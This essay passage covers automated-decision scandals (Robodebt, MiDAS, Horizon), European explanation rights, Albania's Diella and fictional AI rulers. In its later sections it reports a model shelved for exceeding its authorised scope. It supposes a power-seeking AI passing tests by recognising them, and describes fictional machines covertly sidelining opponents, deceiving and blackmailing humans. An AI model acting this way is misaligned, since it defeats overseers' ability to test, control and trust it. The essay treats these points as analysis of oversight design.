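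Unlike COMPAS, which only advised a judge, Australia's Robodebt scheme produced demands for money. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with their yearly income in tax office records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated anything above the reported amount as undeclared income. The recipient then had to prove otherwise or repay the benefits.

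Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 per fortnight on average, so the program infers that she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to owe

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850.

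The mistake in robodebt's income averaging is easy to see once someone explains the calculation. But the department's letters didn't say why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they didn't include a phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about the averaging in 2017. He told the ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

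Some officials had known about the problem from the start. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The anti-corruption commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee in 2015. It also found that another official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the government's complaints investigator, in 2017. The Ombudsman then concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

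Tribunals repeatedly rejected the averaging in individual appeals, but the department continued to use it on everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department cancelled it, which left the court with nothing to decide. That September, the government's senior legal adviser warned that aspects of the averaging broke the law. In November, about four years after the scheme began, the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

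*Accountability and justice* estimates that by then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had collected almost A$752 million. Other counts of the people affected range from about 450,000 to more than 500,000, with the higher figure coming from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. There is no official error rate. The Royal Commission found the results "frequently inaccurate", and the government cancelled every debt based on averaging without working out who might really have been overpaid. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry connected the scheme with at least three suicides.

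The government refunded the money and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average share works out at A$3,800. Services Australia expects to send fixed payments by March 2027 and to start individually assessed ones in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, considerably more than all the debts it raised.

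### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused people of fraud. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared benefit claims with wage reports from employers. Each report covered three months, and the software often spread the wages evenly over every week. If the resulting figures conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud.

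A man might earn $9,100 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose his job, and claim $362 a week in benefits for the remaining six. His wages average $700 a week over the whole quarter, so he would seem to have worked while claiming. The agency could demand that he repay the $2,172 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,860 before interest. If he didn't pay, the state could take the money from his wages and tax refunds. If he saw the notice, he would learn of the accusation but not that it was based on averaging his wages.

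The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and reported in 2017 that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 made by the software alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the figures don't prove that staff halved the error rate. But the 44% error rate suggests that human review can't be relied on to catch a machine's mistakes.

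Claimants' lawyers exposed the problem by suing, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015, after nearly two years. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued for compensation in 2015, arguing that the state had taken their property without a fair process. The state disputed whether they could claim damages at all until July 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). According to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*, the ruling lets most people sue for money when their rights under the state constitution are violated. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, in addition to about $21 million it had already refunded.

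### The Post Office's missing money

Horizon, which Fujitsu built for the Post Office, was accounting software and didn't decide anything. From 1999 it recorded transactions in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. If it showed that a branch should have more cash than was in the till, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted them.

Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. In 2015, a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four transfers, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The Post Office corrected that error, but in earlier years many sub-postmasters had covered false shortfalls from their savings. They couldn't check the central records to find out what had happened. Many remember helpline staff telling them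 that nobody else was having trouble.

English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, a prosecutor had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless the defendant had evidence that it wasn't. The best evidence was Fujitsu's own log of errors, which sub-postmasters didn't have. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. The public inquiry found that senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon was capable of error, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while prosecuting (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

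Campaigning sub-postmasters, journalists and a few politicians uncovered the errors. In 2019, twenty years after Horizon arrived, 555 sub-postmasters won a High Court case in which the judge found that the system's original version was not remotely robust. Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The inquiry needed 226 days of hearings and more than 270,000 documents to establish what had gone wrong, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

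By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress to over 7,300 people. Nobody can calculate an overall error rate, because it is no longer possible to reconstruct every shortfall. The inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides, Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reported. Some sub-postmasters died before they received full redress, according to The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025).

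### How an error became a debt

Computer errors ruined people in Australia, Michigan and Britain because officials presumed that the computer was right and left the people it accused to prove otherwise. Those people usually had much less evidence than the officials did. Australia's Robodebt scheme covered income going back to 2010, so somebody might have needed payslips from a café that had since closed, while the department had legal powers to ask employers for their records.

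An invented example shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people on benefits hide income, and a check flags all of them along with 10% of the honest people, another 9,900. Only about 9% of those flagged have hidden anything. If officials must confirm each case with the employer, they will clear almost all the honest people. If recipients must disprove the accusation and half of the honest ones can't find their payslips, 4,950 honest people will end up in debt, about five for every cheat. The imbalance grows as cheating becomes rarer. The Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule, according to the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

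The staff who dealt with the public usually couldn't explain the result either. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that as complaints about Robodebt grew, the department hired temporary workers who didn't know enough to handle them. Wisconsin's supreme court couldn't find out how a score treated men and women. Officials who can't explain a figure also can't easily admit that it is wrong, so they tend to repeat it.

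None of this required artificial intelligence. Danaher's fear that people would no longer understand public decisions came true here with simple arithmetic. People couldn't understand the decisions because the workings were secret or the accounting software was too technical for them to examine, and disclosure to a competent expert would have solved most of that. These cases are therefore weak evidence about systems too complex for anyone to follow, but much stronger evidence about institutions, which defended a machine's output for between two and twenty years after people began to complain or suffer from it. An AI arbiter would be harder to understand than these systems, and institutions would still tend to defend its output.

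Human officials also make false accusations. The digital records later made it possible to find and refund hundreds of thousands of people. But an Australian official working by hand could never have sent so many wrong demands, and would probably have met enough recipients to notice that they were telling the truth.

### Would a system that could explain itself have helped?

A language model could have written everyone accused under Robodebt a clear, accurate letter explaining that the department had divided their yearly income by 26 and assumed they earned that amount every fortnight. The woman who was out of work for half the year could then have pointed out the mistake in one sentence. The model could also have read her payslips and corrected the calculation that evening. Corrections like this would have spared many people months of distress.

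This would have worked only if the department had let the model cancel debts. The department carried on even after its own lawyers and the tribunals had explained the flaw. A model instructed to apply the average would have explained the average and still requested payment. In Michigan, even a perfect explanation would have been useless because it would have sat in an online account that nobody opened.

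A fluent explanation might have made things worse for the sub-postmasters. A model given only the branch accounts would have based its explanation of the missing £24,000 on them, perhaps citing who was on duty when the shortfall appeared. It couldn't have mentioned a software fault that wasn't in its data. A jury might have found this explanation more convincing than a bare printout, even though both rested on the same error.

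An explanation could have helped more at sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. If the report showed how much of the score came from his age, the judge could avoid punishing him for being young.

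In the other cases, a different burden of proof would have helped more than better explanations. If the Australian department had needed a wage record for each disputed fortnight before it demanded money, averaging could not have created a debt. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was working, it would have had to disclose the error logs or drop the case.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

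European law addresses the problem by giving individuals rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them if a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

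The word "solely" leaves a large gap. MiDAS would have fallen under article 22, and Robodebt probably would have too, but Post Office managers decided to prosecute, and a judge sentenced Loomis. Criminal sentencing is in any case outside the regulation, under a separate EU directive. The EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a person approve whatever the score suggests therefore doesn't take the decision out of article 22.

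On 27 February 2025 the court explained what a person can ask for. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR (2025)*. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the check, but the company gave only a limited explanation and claimed that the rest was a trade secret, as Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes.

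The judgment in C-203/22 requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's summary in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. National law may not exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

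Under a rule like this, Northpointe would have had to show Wisconsin's judges its formula, even if Loomis never saw it. The rule is harder to satisfy for a language model, because the model's written reasons may not describe what produced its answer. A company that passed those reasons on might misstate the principles it had applied. A landlord who screened tenants with a language model could still rerun an application with a higher income and report whether the answer changed.

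### Whether the rights have changed any decisions

The Austrian customer won a better explanation, but no one has to give her a phone contract as a result. The EU court doesn't decide the dispute, so an Austrian court still had to apply the ruling. There seem to be no figures on how often people in Europe get an explanation, or how often the decision then changes. Without them, Adams-Prassl's conclusion that the European right has failed to secure accurate decisions is an informed judgement.

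In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to give them information about the decisions. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring program. European data protection law applied during the last part of the affair but didn't stop the false accusations. The data protection authority fined the tax administration in 2021 and 2022, after the harm was done.

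Rights that each person must exercise alone work poorly against errors that affect many people at once. Someone with an A$500 debt may pay it rather than request an explanation. If she does complain, the department can cancel her debt and keep using the rule, as it did in Masterton's case. The errors in Australia, Michigan and Britain came to light through class actions, legal clinics and campaigns. A right to an explanation would probably help most by getting the formula to lawyers and campaigners early. One letter explaining that the department divided annual income by 26 would have shown a lawyer what was wrong with hundreds of thousands of debts.

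The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a public body to audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but on these points promised only to consider a new law and an auditor.

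Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. He had ruled against Robodebt's income averaging as a tribunal member in 2017. An explanation would have told recipients what was wrong with their debts, but the department already knew that from its lawyers and from rulings like his.

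## Whether benevolent AI rulers in fiction are a realistic model

The Australian department and the British Post Office defended their computer systems partly to protect themselves. In some science fiction, most people live well under the rule of machines that have no such motive and are far more capable than any official.

### Minds and Machines

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set much of his science fiction in the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Immensely intelligent AIs called Minds run its starships and many of its artificial worlds. In a 1994 essay, *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks wrote that anyone, human or machine, can call a vote on any issue. Machines usually carry out the result, and humans take turns as liaison officers.

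Banks's Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to stop him killing again. Banks didn't explain who establishes that he was the killer. The Culture manages without AI arbiters mainly because its people have few disputes that would need a court.

*Excession* (1996) does show a Mind acting as a judge. A ship called the Grey Area reads a retired officer's memories, confirms that he took part in a genocide, and punishes him with nightmares of what his victims suffered. The evidence could hardly be better, but the other Minds shun the ship because they think it deeply wrong to read people's minds without permission. They evidently don't think being right about a man's guilt entitles a ship to judge him this way.

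Isaac Asimov (1950) imagined a less cheerful version in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. Computers called the Machines manage the world economy, but small things start to go wrong. A canal falls behind schedule, and a few people lose their jobs. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group opposed to the Machines. He can't check the Machines' work, because each generation of computers helped design a more complicated one until no human could follow the result.

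The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines are causing the trouble themselves. Asimov's robots obey a First Law against harming a human being. According to COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, the Machines have widened it to forbid harming humanity or letting humanity come to harm. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they are quietly removing their opponents from positions of power. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

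### Why the stories deserve a serious answer

Human tyrants oppress people mostly because they want something from them or fear them. A Mind needs no taxes or soldiers and has little to fear from a crowd, so it can allow people enormous freedom while giving up almost nothing. Its rule therefore doesn't have to be the tyranny that many people expect from a superior intelligence. In Banks's novels, voters also largely choose the society's aims. To that extent, the Minds' authority doesn't depend on their knowing best, which Estlund thought could not justify authority by itself.

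The stories are also useful because they specify what good rule would need. Banks stipulated that the rulers' goodwill is real and known, that no company or state owns them, and that there are many of them to check one another. He also made goods abundant and let people leave. Asimov's Machines meet fewer of these conditions. They run the whole Earth, so their opponents have nowhere to go, and no rival machine contradicts them.

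In the film *Mercy* (2026), by contrast, a detective accused of murdering his wife has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge, or the state will execute him. The judge can search cameras and phone records across the city. But the people who set up the court made the accused disprove the charge, much as Australia did with people on benefits, and even a perfectly honest machine would produce injustice under that rule.

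### Knowing that the ruler means well

In Asimov's stories, engineers build the First Law into every robot's brain. In the Culture, AIs design new AIs to enjoy existence and to want to understand things. A few of these AIs still turn out badly and must choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile.

Nobody can yet build goodwill into a language model so directly. Developers train it and then test how it behaves. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company had planned to release it to the public in October.

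Staying within its permissions is a much more modest requirement for a model than goodwill. An AI arbiter with permission to read the lease and bank statements in an eviction case should not go looking for the tenant's medical records, even if it thinks they would help her. A developer that can't reliably get even this restraint from a model is far from being able to promise a Mind. But testers can sometimes detect a lack of restraint before a court relies on the model, by leaving such records within its reach and checking whether it opens them.

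It is harder to learn much from a test that a program passes. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that a program is benevolent, and a benevolent program would pass their test 99% of the time. A program that aims only to stay in power would pass just as often if it could tell it was being tested, so a pass should leave their estimate at 90%. If it couldn't tell, and passed only half the time, one pass would raise their estimate to about 95%, and five passes in a row on independent hidden tests would raise it above 99%. Hidden tests are therefore very valuable, but only while the program can't distinguish them from real cases, and a ruler much cleverer than its examiners would probably be good at distinguishing them.

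Calvin has the same difficulty. On her theory, benevolent Machines would gently remove their opponents, but Machines that only wanted to keep control might do the same, so she can't tell from what she observes which kind she has. Readers of the Culture novels can trust the Minds more easily because Banks often shows them the Minds' conversations with one another, whereas a citizen of the Culture mainly sees what the Minds do.

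Goodwill towards humanity could also be dangerous in a judge. Suppose a city will riot, and twenty people will die, unless a court convicts somebody of a notorious murder. A Machine that protected humanity as a whole might convict an innocent man to save the twenty, though any decent judge would acquit him. Asimov's original First Law, which protected each human being, would at least have made the Machine hesitate. A developer who wanted a benevolent arbiter would have to decide which kind of benevolence to give it, and a defendant has good reason to insist on one that puts his innocence ahead of public order.

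### A ruler that nobody owns: Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to appointing an AI ruler, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as minister for public procurement. He promised that it would award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes him as saying that Diella "has no personal interests". The opposition called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional.

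Diella has done much less than Rama promised. It began in 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, and its known achievements are still those of an assistant. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports the government's own count of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents.

The procurement system itself hardly exists yet. In March 2026 Rama set a completion target of 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reported his later announcement that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had approved them, and building could start. Under the latest plan, described in Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, tasks that fall well short of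 choosing who wins. Rama has also announced a second program, Gjoni, and says that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. No published report shows that Diella has awarded a contract.

Diella is also not legally a minister. On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament to the decrees behind the appointment. The court held that it could not review decrees of this kind and that the members lacked standing, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

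In its full reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality. The official or body that holds the legal power remains responsible for anything done through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wanted human oversight and a way to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with its data. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

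The people who build and instruct Diella may have a cousin in the construction business, although Rama was right that the program does not. The decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he controls the program that is supposed to clean up his own government's tenders. A year after the appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the state agency that developed Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by a network of journalists. Nobody has shown that anyone corrupted the program, but a losing bidder who distrusts the agency has little reason to trust its software.

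Freeing an AI from its owner, as Banks did, would create a different problem, because no company could then withdraw it if it behaved badly. If a Mind behaved badly, humans could only hope that other Minds would deal with it. Dividing control of an AI arbiter would be safer. The government would pay for the program, an independent body could suspend it, and neither could tell it how to rule in a particular case. Courts already treat human judges in a similar way, and Albania's court has asked for the power of suspension.

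### Many rulers who check one another

The Culture has a great many Minds, which differ in temperament and sometimes in politics. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, an alien empire, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined.

Even in fiction this protection is imperfect. In *Excession*, some Minds secretly provoke a war with the Affront, a species that enjoys cruelty, because they think the Culture should have stopped that cruelty long ago. Other Minds grow suspicious and expose them, but too late to prevent the war from starting. The plan is hard for the others to anticipate because the conspirators mean well.

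Real AI systems are probably more alike than Minds. In Kohli's experiment, nine language models carried about as much information as two independent ones. A court could test rival arbiters on the same cases and choose a pair that seldom make the same mistakes, but it would also need people who could tell which was right when they disagreed. In *Excession*, Minds do almost all the detective work, and most humans never hear of the plot. If an ordinary citizen can't follow an argument between two superior intelligences, having two protects her only if at least one is honest and can stop the other.

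### Plenty, and disputes that it wouldn't settle

In the Culture, everyone can have a home, so nobody faces eviction. Banks observed that without scarcity there is little motive or opportunity for crimes against property. Abundance also makes rulers, human or AI, look better than they are, because they rarely have to take something from one person to give it to another.

Abundance of goods is the easiest of Banks's conditions to verify, because anyone can see whether it holds. It plainly doesn't hold in any country where a court would use an AI arbiter today. Cheap AI could make hearings abundant, but a city with 1,000 flats and 1,500 families would still have 500 families without a flat.

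A few disputes would survive even in a world of abundance. Two parents may both want the same child, and a man accused of assault wants to clear his name however rich he is. Banks considered the case of a parent who maltreats a child. After a small local vote, people close to the family may supervise the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help. He thus left the decision to people who knew the child and gave the Mind an advisory role. This is close to what Quebec or Singapore would accept from a judge who uses AI, and rather far from rule by Minds.

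### Leaving

Anyone may leave the Culture, but they lose access to its technology. Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, also supervises where they go and may interfere if it sees fit. Even so, a ruler has some reason to treat people well if they can leave. If millions left every year, the Minds would know something was wrong.

Being able to leave is much less useful to someone who is already in a dispute. A tenant can't emigrate to avoid an eviction hearing, and no country would let a man accused of murder choose a different legal system after his arrest. Even someone who could move might find the same company's model deciding cases in their new home. For an AI arbiter, the closest equivalent to leaving is a right to a fresh hearing before a human judge, at a price that a losing tenant can afford. Outsiders can easily check whether this right is real by asking how many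 losing parties used it, what it cost them and how long they waited. If a human court closed because hardly anyone used it, everyone would lose that option, including people who had never needed it before.

### Citizens or pets

Critics of the Culture often find its humans idle, dependent and powerless, and some of their best evidence comes from Banks himself. Starships don't need human crews, and he described the humans aboard as having a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". When passengers suggest a detour to watch a supernova, even the most arrogant ship will "at least pretend to listen". In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, the critic Alan Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism "writ not just large but as large as possible", but he also thinks this utopia has dark places and may contain the seeds of its own critique.

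In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails Gurgeh, a champion game player, into travelling to a brutal empire and competing in the game that chooses its emperor. He learns only at the end that the Minds meant his playing to bring the empire down. The result is arguably good for the empire's subjects. Gurgeh might have agreed to the plan if anyone had asked him honestly, but the Minds gave him no chance to refuse it.

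Defenders can answer that depending on someone isn't the same as being controlled by them. People already depend on engineers for clean water without feeling like pets. In the Culture nothing is compulsory, people live for centuries in good health, and the votes before the war with the Idirans had real consequences. Horza, the hero of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), shares the critic's distrust of machine intelligence and fights for the Idirans because of it. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) reads the book as the story of a man who gradually realises he has been on the wrong side. This is a fair reading of the plot, but Banks chose to make Horza's allies religious conquerors, and someone could reject both them and the Minds.

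The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The Culture's humans may be in that position however well the Minds treat them. That depends largely on whether a human majority could overrule the Minds on something the Minds cared about. The essay suggests that it might on a habitat, but probably couldn't on a ship. Pettit's test also works well for AI arbiters. If a parliament could replace an arbiter tomorrow and still have enough human judges to take its place, people depend on the arbiter as they depend on waterworks. If it couldn't, their position is closer to that of the ship's passengers.

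The Culture's popularity doesn't show that its AI rulers are legitimate. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) recalls a friend who compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand. She said that if dogs of any breed are released there, their descendants look like all the others within a couple of generations. A way of life can likewise spread because people slip into it easily, whether or not it is good for them. If everyone drifted into using AI arbiters because they were quick and polite, that would be strong evidence that people accepted them but only weak evidence that the arbiters had a right to rule.

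### What a story is evidence of

A coherent story can refute a claim that something is impossible. Anyone who says that rule by a superior intelligence must be cruel, or must abolish voting, has to explain what is incoherent about Banks's Culture. This argument has some value, but less than it seems to, because a novelist can skip the difficult parts. Banks never had to write the procedure for deciding who gets a slap-drone, and a wrongly accused man would care about that procedure more than anything else in the essay.

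Stories can also show that one condition depends on another. *Excession* suggests that many well-meaning rulers may still need outsiders to watch them. Asimov's story shows that a law protecting humanity can fail to protect a particular man with unwelcome opinions.

But stories can't show how likely any of this is, because writers choose the outcomes. A detailed story can also make its outcome seem more likely than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a deadly flood caused by a California earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The North American flood must be at least as likely, because it includes the Californian case.

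The Culture depends on five conditions holding at once. If each had an 80% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50% each, the figure would be about 3%. Nobody knows the real chances, and they aren't independent, because a well-meaning ruler would be more likely to let people leave. The calculation shows only why a fictional society can be attractive in every detail and still be a poor forecast. A small-claims court using an AI program doesn't need all five conditions to hold. If losers can get a fresh hearing before a human judge and an independent body can switch the program off, the court can find out how well it works without first knowing that it is well-meaning.
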